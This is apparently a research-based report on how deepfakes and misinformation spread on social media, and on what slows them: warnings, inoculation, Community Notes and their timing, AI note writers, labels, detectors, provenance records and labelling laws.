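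Journalists submit only cases that someone already doubts, so the figure doesn't mean that people dismiss a third of real videos. It includes honest confusion as well as lies. WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) describes people using AI to turn a protest into a meme, which others then circulate as real. Such memes can make people doubt the protest itself, even if nobody set out to deny it.

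### Perceived threat and the wish to correct others

A few studies have measured how people perceive the threat of misinformation and their ability to deal with it. They suggest that perceived threat can motivate people to correct falsehoods, while whether people check information depends more on whether they feel able to.

In *Combating health misinformation on social media through fact-checking*, Sun and Ma (2023) surveyed 341 people using protection motivation theory. People who saw more reward in checking health claims and felt better able to cope were more willing to verify them. Perceived threat was linked to verification mainly among more empathetic people. Threat, reward and coping were all associated with greater willingness to correct others.

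In *Presumed Influence of Health Misinformation's Threat to Others*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the two parts of threat in an experiment with 903 Chinese adults. People who thought misinformation would affect others severely were more willing to correct it, partly because they expected to feel guilty if they did nothing and partly because they felt hope. Thinking others were likely to be affected made no significant difference overall, although the relationship depended on how close those others were. The tap-water customer might therefore correct the video in the family chat because she fears her mother will stop drinking water, rather than because many strangers will see it.

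Both studies measured intentions, not actual corrections.

### Teaching people what to do

Danish health authorities made videos, titled "Can you trust what you read?", that combined a warning with an efficacy appeal. The videos told people to ask who is making a claim, how many others are making it, and whether it is too far-fetched. Rasmussen, Lindekilde and Petersen (2024), in *Public Health Communication Reduces COVID-19 Misinformation Sharing and Boosts Self-Efficacy*, compared a three-minute version, a 15-second version and a brief accuracy reminder with no intervention.

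In one experiment, 2,232 people said how likely they were to share each of 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. In another, 2,012 people rated the threat from false information and their ability to avoid spreading it. The table gives the effects on scales from 0 to 1, with statistically significant results in bold.

| Outcome | Three-minute video | 15-second video | Accuracy reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
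| Sharing false headlines | **−0.055** | −0.002 | −0.017 |
| Sharing true headlines | +0.028 | +0.025 | +0.026 |
| Gap between true and false | **+0.082** | **+0.027** | **+0.043** |
| Perceived threat | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Self-efficacy | **+0.06** | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Response efficacy | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The three-minute video cut willingness to share false headlines by about a third, from an average of roughly 0.16, without reducing willingness to share true ones. It widened the gap between the two by 0.42 standard deviations, which means that it improved discernment about what to share, whereas the American deepfake warning had only increased doubt. The video also raised self-efficacy without making people feel more threatened.

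That pattern suggests that self-efficacy helped, but Rasmussen and colleagues measured it in a different sample from the main sharing experiment's, so they can't show that people who felt more capable shared less. The long video also differed from the short one in length and detail, so either could explain its advantage. And Danes trust their health authorities more than people in many countries do.

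The advice would need to change for deepfakes. Asking how many people are making a claim could backfire if thousands of accounts have reposted the tap-water video. Asking who is making the claim works only if viewers check which account posted the video instead of relying on the face on the screen.

#### Inoculation

Inoculation, which is modelled on vaccination, warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the attempt and then refutes it. To prepare people for videos of fake doctors, a health agency could show an AI-generated surgeon selling moon dust as a cure for hiccups, then point out the invented job title, the claim of a secret danger and the link to a shop, and explain how to look up a doctor's registration. The warning supplies a threat, while the refutation and the practice can supply efficacy.

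According to its author, a study described in The Conway Daily Sun found that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. Ternovski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some inoculation methods somewhat improved people's ability to tell real videos from fake ones. The benefit varied with people's digital literacy, political knowledge and party, and with the content of the deepfake. They also cite an experiment in which people got no better at telling real from fake over ten attempts, so practice alone may not be enough.

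To show that inoculation works, researchers need to report discernment, not just how many deepfakes people spot. The Danish result is the clearest measured gain in discernment here, but it comes from skills training with written headlines, so it is uncertain whether there would be a similar gain for deepfake video.

Inoculation that teaches people to look for visual flaws could also go out of date as generators improve, while checking a doctor's registration would stay useful.

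### Does the public need warning?

People who think alarm does more harm than deepfakes can point to deepfakes' modest advantage over older kinds of falsehood. An experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger found that deepfakes deceived many people, but no more than text or audio did. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* adds that they harmed attitudes towards their target about as much as negative campaign advertisements did. If so, a special warning about video adds little protection beyond ordinary scepticism, and it gives liars an excuse to dismiss real footage as fake.

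Nate Persily of Stanford University told Axios in September 2026 that he worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake than about AI-made media duping people. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University added that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

The case for warning people starts with evidence that some deepfakes do harm that false text does not. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people, found that fake videos of sex, corruption and prejudice scandals damaged politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks reduced the damage. Repetition may add to the harm, since seeing the Pelosi deepfake twice hurt her reputation more than seeing it once, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*.

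Withholding warnings may not preserve trust either. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) report that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones. Viewers who discover deepfakes on their own could become just as suspicious as those who read a warning, without learning how to check whether a video is real.

Many advocates of warnings want them to include practical help. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told The American Prospect (*American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, 2026) that platforms should raise awareness and help voters spot AI content. He also wants campaigns to mark their authentic videos so voters can recognise them. According to its *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS has promoted a similar approach since 2018 under the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic". It puts much of its effort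 into giving journalists access to forensic experts.

How common deepfakes are also affects whether a warning is worthwhile. Suppose a warning makes people 10 percentage points more likely to reject any video, real or fake, which is close to what happened in the American experiments. If p is the share of videos that are fake, the warning does more good than harm only when

benefit of rejecting a fake ÷ cost of rejecting a real video > (1 − p) / p

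Among 1,000 videos that include 10 deepfakes, such a warning would lead a viewer to reject one more deepfake and 99 more real videos. For the warning to do more good than harm, the benefit of rejecting a deepfake would have to be more than 99 times the harm of rejecting a real video. If half of the advertisements in which a doctor sells a supplement were fake, the benefit would only have to be greater than the harm. Ignoring a real supplement advertisement also does most people very little harm, so a warning about doctors who sell remedies online is easier to justify than a warning about video in general.

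An experiment could test the breadth of a warning and its efficacy. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive a warning about all videos, a warning about doctors selling remedies, or no warning. Some people in each warning group would also get instructions for checking a doctor's registration. A day later, everyone would see real and fake videos in an ordinary-looking feed. The researchers would record which videos people believed, checked and shared, and how threatened and how capable they felt. If the EPPM is right, the instructions should lead more people to check, and warnings without them should produce more avoidance or indiscriminate distrust.

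## What slows a deepfake once it is posted

Platforms can slow the tap-water video by lowering either of the two factors that make up R, the viewers per share and the probability of resharing. Removing the video or ranking it lower reduces the number of people who see it. Adding a correction, an AI label, a reminder about accuracy or a pause before sharing can make viewers less likely to reshare it. Detection software and records of a file's origin can help indirectly, by letting these measures start sooner.

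### How much of the spread is already over

Most posts get their views quickly. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) checked the view counts of about 5,000 random tweets over eleven hours, and again after a day. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to get half of its first day's views. If the rate of new views halves every h hours, the share of views already past after t hours is

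Share already past = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

In CONVEX, a dataset of misleading posts on X, the median AI video had been up for 11.3 hours before someone wrote its first Community Note. If its views had a half-life of 79.5 minutes, the video would already have received 99.7% of them by then.

Popular posts stay active longer than random tweets, most of which hardly anyone sees. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) provides a better estimate, based on 40,078 posts on X followed between March and June 2023. Displaying a note cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that, without a note, only about 25% of reposts would have come after the time it was displayed. The table repeats this calculation for faster and slower notes.

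| When the note appeared | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Implied share already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 72% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 89% |
| After 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 98% |

A half-life of about nine hours roughly fits these shares. By the same calculation, 59% of views come before the note, compared with 75% of reposts, so views fade more slowly than reposts.

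The next table uses the nine-hour half-life to compare removing a video with displaying a note. The figures for notes apply a 46% cut to later reposts regardless of delay, which overstates the effect of very late notes. The last row uses the average delay for displayed notes, 26 hours, which Laprevotte (2026) cites in *Needs More Ratings*.

| Time of action | Reposts already past | Total reposts prevented by removal | Total reposts prevented by a note |
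|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7% | 93% | 43% |
| 11.3 hours | 58% | 42% | 19% |
| 26 hours | 86% | 14% | 6% |

A note after one hour would therefore prevent about three times as many reposts as complete removal after 26 hours. Removal often takes much longer. The fake menopause video stayed on TikTok for more than six weeks after the professor whose face it used found out about it. Removing a video from one platform also leaves copies elsewhere, such as the one in the family group chat.

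Ranking a post lower can achieve much of the effect of deleting it. Suppose each share directly leads to an average of 0.6 reposts (R = 0.6). If the platform halves the audience of each later share, R falls to 0.3 and the total number of further reposts falls by 71%.

### From a written note to a displayed one

A note has no effect on ordinary users until X displays it. Raters must first reach a verdict of "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and X displays only the helpful notes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that 36.2% of the AI videos in CONVEX had at least one note with a verdict, compared with 29.5% of miscaptioned videos. They report that 81.4% of notes on AI videos were rated helpful, presumably counting only notes with a verdict, because most notes never get one. If so, roughly 29% of the AI videos had a displayed note (0.362 × 0.814). The share among all misleading AI videos must be lower,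 since CONVEX leaves out videos without notes.

The wait for a verdict on a note adds to the delay. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes the first note and another 7.2 hours until it gets a verdict. In that sample, 87.9% of notes never got a verdict.

#### Why notes wait for ratings

X's main scoring model estimates how helpful people found a note after allowing for each rater's usual generosity and viewpoint. It then pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few ratings, which protects against a handful of friends approving a bad note. According to Laprevotte, this is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. A note with k ratings passes the main test only if

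average excess helpfulness ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

Excess helpfulness is how far a rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds the model's prediction for that rater. A note with 10 ratings needs an average excess of 0.76, while a note with 50 needs 0.47. A good correction to the tap-water video could therefore wait for hours because few raters had seen it.

Some notes stop receiving ratings before they pass. Laprevotte examined notes that met every other condition and found that 33.7% would pass if they kept receiving equally favourable ratings. But among the older notes in this group, 44.3% got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

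He proposes displaying a note, subject to some further safeguards, once its ratings on eight measures are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already displayed. In a replay of 857,256 notes, adding this rule to X's system would have displayed 39% more notes. Notes that both systems displayed would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier. The extra notes matter more than the extra speed, because with a nine-hour half-life, moving a note from 26 hours to 25.1 hours raises the share of total reposts it prevents only from 6.2% to 6.7%. The rule would also be easier to manipulate. Five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted displayed, compared with 4.0% under X's system.

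#### AI note writers

AI now writes many Community Notes on X. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe a system they run as members of the Community Notes team. Their AI writer produced 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after X began allowing AI writers, although that total includes human notes.

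AI writers are not always faster than human writers. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), displayed notes from an AI writer took a median of 7.38 hours to reach helpful status, compared with 5.90 hours for human notes, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because of when it could submit notes, since late notes collect fewer ratings.

People still have to rate every note, and their time is now the scarcer resource. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes rose 1.59 times between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). Miller and colleagues try to save raters' time by deleting notes that get poor early ratings. Their writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up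 52% of the notes displayed.

Fact-checks appear in ordinary replies much sooner than in Community Notes. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), 99.4% of misleading posts had a fact-checking reply before anyone wrote a note. A platform could use these replies as an early warning, but a single reply is weak evidence that a post is misleading, because 79% of posts that never received a note also had a fact-checking reply within two hours. The number of replies is more informative. By the time a first note typically appears, posts that later had a displayed note had a median of 15.5 fact-checking replies, while posts without any notes had a median of four.

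### What a displayed note does

Slaughter and colleagues compared 6,757 posts that had a displayed note with posts whose proposed notes X never displayed. For each post with a note, they built a weighted average of other posts that had grown in the same way until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and that average afterwards.

| Measure | Change after the note | Change over the post's whole life |
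|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Community Notes change how viewers respond to a post more than how many people see it. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the reach of a post with a note. The drop in views may come from fewer reposts, or from a ranking system that responds to fewer likes and reposts.

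Notes may help slow deepfakes. They were associated with 45.6% fewer later reposts for posts with a single video and 37.9% fewer for posts with only text. The reductions were also among the largest when the note writer's complaint was altered media. Something else about such posts could explain these differences.

Notes also made cascades shallower than their smaller size would predict. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that notes have more influence on people who receive a post through a chain of reposts than on those who get it directly from its author, perhaps because followers share the author's views. A correction might therefore discourage strangers from reposting the tap-water video more than it discourages the fake doctor's followers.

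A very late note can even attract attention to a post. When notes appeared after more than 47 hours, views grew 13.6% more than expected, although likes still grew less than expected.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), a separate analysis of 237,677 cascades, found a larger average effect, a 62.0% reduction in spread. The difference is smaller for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, when its estimates were between 45.6% and 55.2%. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. But they don't seem to reduce authors' later misleading posts, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

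#### The rollout study

An earlier study found no significant reduction in engagement after X introduced Community Notes. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) compared tweets from before and after notes became visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022, and worldwide that December. Notes at first appeared to reduce engagement. After the American rollout, retweets of misleading tweets with helpful notes fell by 35.5% relative to misleading tweets without notes.

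The researchers then ran the same comparison on tweets that note writers had called "not misleading". X displayed no notes on these tweets, so the rollout should not have affected them, yet their retweets fell by 39.5%. Something else had probably changed on the platform. When the researchers compared the misleading tweets with these, the effect of the rollout was no longer significant.

The rollout study's result is compatible with the later ones. Notes took an average of 2.23 days to appear after the worldwide rollout, by which time few reposts were left to prevent. The estimate for the American rollout was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% fewer retweets to 17% more. That range includes the 11.6% reduction in total reposts that Slaughter and colleagues found. The rollout study measured the total engagement of different tweets, while the later studies followed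 the same posts before and after a note appeared, which better detects an effect that starts late.

### Reminders and pauses before sharing

A reminder about accuracy can work from the first viewer because the platform doesn't need to know which posts are false. This early start gives even a weak reminder an advantage over a note. If R is 0.6, lowering the reshare rate by 5% from the start reduces R to 0.57 and total reposts by 11.6%, the same reduction as from the average displayed note.

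The experiments described earlier suggest that reminders can improve what people share, though sometimes only slightly. These experiments mostly used headlines, so they don't show whether a reminder would have a 5% effect on a deepfake.

A pause before sharing acts at the same step. It gives the customer's sister a moment to reconsider, but a pause of a few seconds gives note writers almost no extra time. A pause applied to every post would also discourage people from sharing the water company's honest notice. To judge a pause fairly, researchers would have to count reshares of true and false warnings separately.

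### AI labels

Labeling a post "AI-generated" reduces belief in it more reliably than it reduces sharing. For *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online, with or without a label. In the first of their two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27.

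On average, the labels lowered people's stated likelihood of sharing by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. But labels that said only that AI had made the image had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post. Participants judged still images in a survey, so the effect on actual reshares of a video could be larger or smaller.

The effect may be weak partly because an AI label describes how a post was made, not whether its claim is true. A viewer who learns that the tap-water doctor is synthetic still doesn't know whether the water is safe. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which labels made no difference to how persuasive written messages about public policy were.

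*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that labels could also lead viewers to reject true information, because they may confuse whether an image is authentic with whether the accompanying information is true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. If a water company used a synthetic presenter for a real safety notice, a label could reduce trust in good advice.

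#### Do unlabelled fakes gain credibility?

When some posts have labels, viewers may assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Everyone saw six real and six AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six fakes had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

The labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations, while unlabelled images gained roughly 0.05. Six of the nine unlabelled images were real, so the average over all nine doesn't show whether the fakes gained anything.

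Even if they did, labels could still be worthwhile. Let c be the share of fakes with a label, and suppose that each unlabelled fake gains a fifth of what each labelled one loses. The average change in the perceived authenticity of fakes is then

−0.27c + 0.054(1 − c)

This is negative when c exceeds one sixth, so labels would make fakes less believable on average if platforms labelled more than about 17% of them. The real threshold could be higher, because viewers who see labels more often may come to rely on them more.

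### Why detectors do worse on real posts

Automatic detectors could identify a deepfake before anyone sees it, but they are unreliable on social media. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and real posts that people had wrongly called deepfakes. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The best detectors from universities and governments reached only 73.67% for videos and 74.78% for images. Paid detectors generally did better than free ones, but they also had trouble with these political deepfakes.

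One cause is that detectors are trained on videos that look different from real posts. The videos in common training sets show one clearly visible face, usually from the front, and come from a few known generators. Political deepfakes can show several people or mix real and synthetic elements, and their makers use many tools. New generators also leave different traces from old ones. When Chrysidis and colleagues tested detectors on images from X, performance declined steadily as generators evolved.

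Compression is another cause. Platforms shrink and re-encode uploads to save storage and bandwidth, which can erase the small irregularities that detectors rely on. Most of the images that Lin and colleagues tested were 720p or lower, while one widely used training set consists of sharp images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of compression in *Bridging the Gap*. They trained four detectors on videos never uploaded to a social network, then tested them on copies that had passed through Facebook or YouTube. The detectors recognised real videos about as well as detectors trained on shared videos did, but missed many more fakes. Further training on shared videos recovered much of the loss. Since platforms limit automated uploads, the researchers also built a program that imitates a platform's compression using fewer than 50 uploaded videos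 at each resolution. In most cases, training on its output worked about as well as training on shared videos. Such training helps with compression, but not with generators missing from the training data.

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when deepfakes are rare. The detector in the Canadian election study caught 77.9% of AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. If it performed equally well on a million videos that included 1,000 deepfakes, it would catch 779 deepfakes and flag about 8,000 real videos. A platform that removed everything it flagged would remove about ten real videos for every deepfake. Sending flagged videos to human reviewers instead would do less damage but add some delay.

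### Provenance records

A platform can check where a file came from instead of looking for signs of fakery. C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record shows which camera or program produced the file and how it was edited. If the tap-water video had such a record, the platform could label it as AI-generated before anyone watched it.

The record attached to a video can be lost when someone makes a screen recording or a program discards the attached data, and a person running a model at home doesn't have to add one. A missing record is weak evidence of whether a video is real or fake. Lin and colleagues warn that marking some content could falsely reassure people about unmarked fakes.

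A valid record doesn't make a claim true either, because someone can still give correctly signed footage a false caption.

### Labelling laws

Laws can require AI companies to mark content when they create it, so that labelling doesn't have to wait for a detector or a note. The table summarises the rules in China and the EU (from Pawelczyk and colleagues) and in California (from Wittenberg and colleagues).

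| Jurisdiction | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| China | Visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | September 2025 |
| European Union | Labels on publicly available AI-generated media, particularly deepfakes, under the AI Act | Scheduled for August 2026 |
| California | Clear and conspicuous disclosure for AI-generated images, video and audio, under the AI Transparency Act | Passed in September 2024 |

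The rules in China, the EU and California require content to be labelled, not removed. China's rule also penalises removing labels and labelling human-made content as AI-generated. The EU's fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The EU date is a planned start and the California date is when a bill passed, so readers will need to check the current legal texts to see which duties apply in December 2026.

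There is little evidence on how well companies comply. Most of the AI-made advertisements in the US midterms had no label, but many may not have needed one. Auditors could measure compliance by generating videos with each major tool, uploading them to each platform, and noting whether and how soon a label appears. They should also upload screen recordings of the same videos, because anyone who wants to deceive viewers can easily make them.
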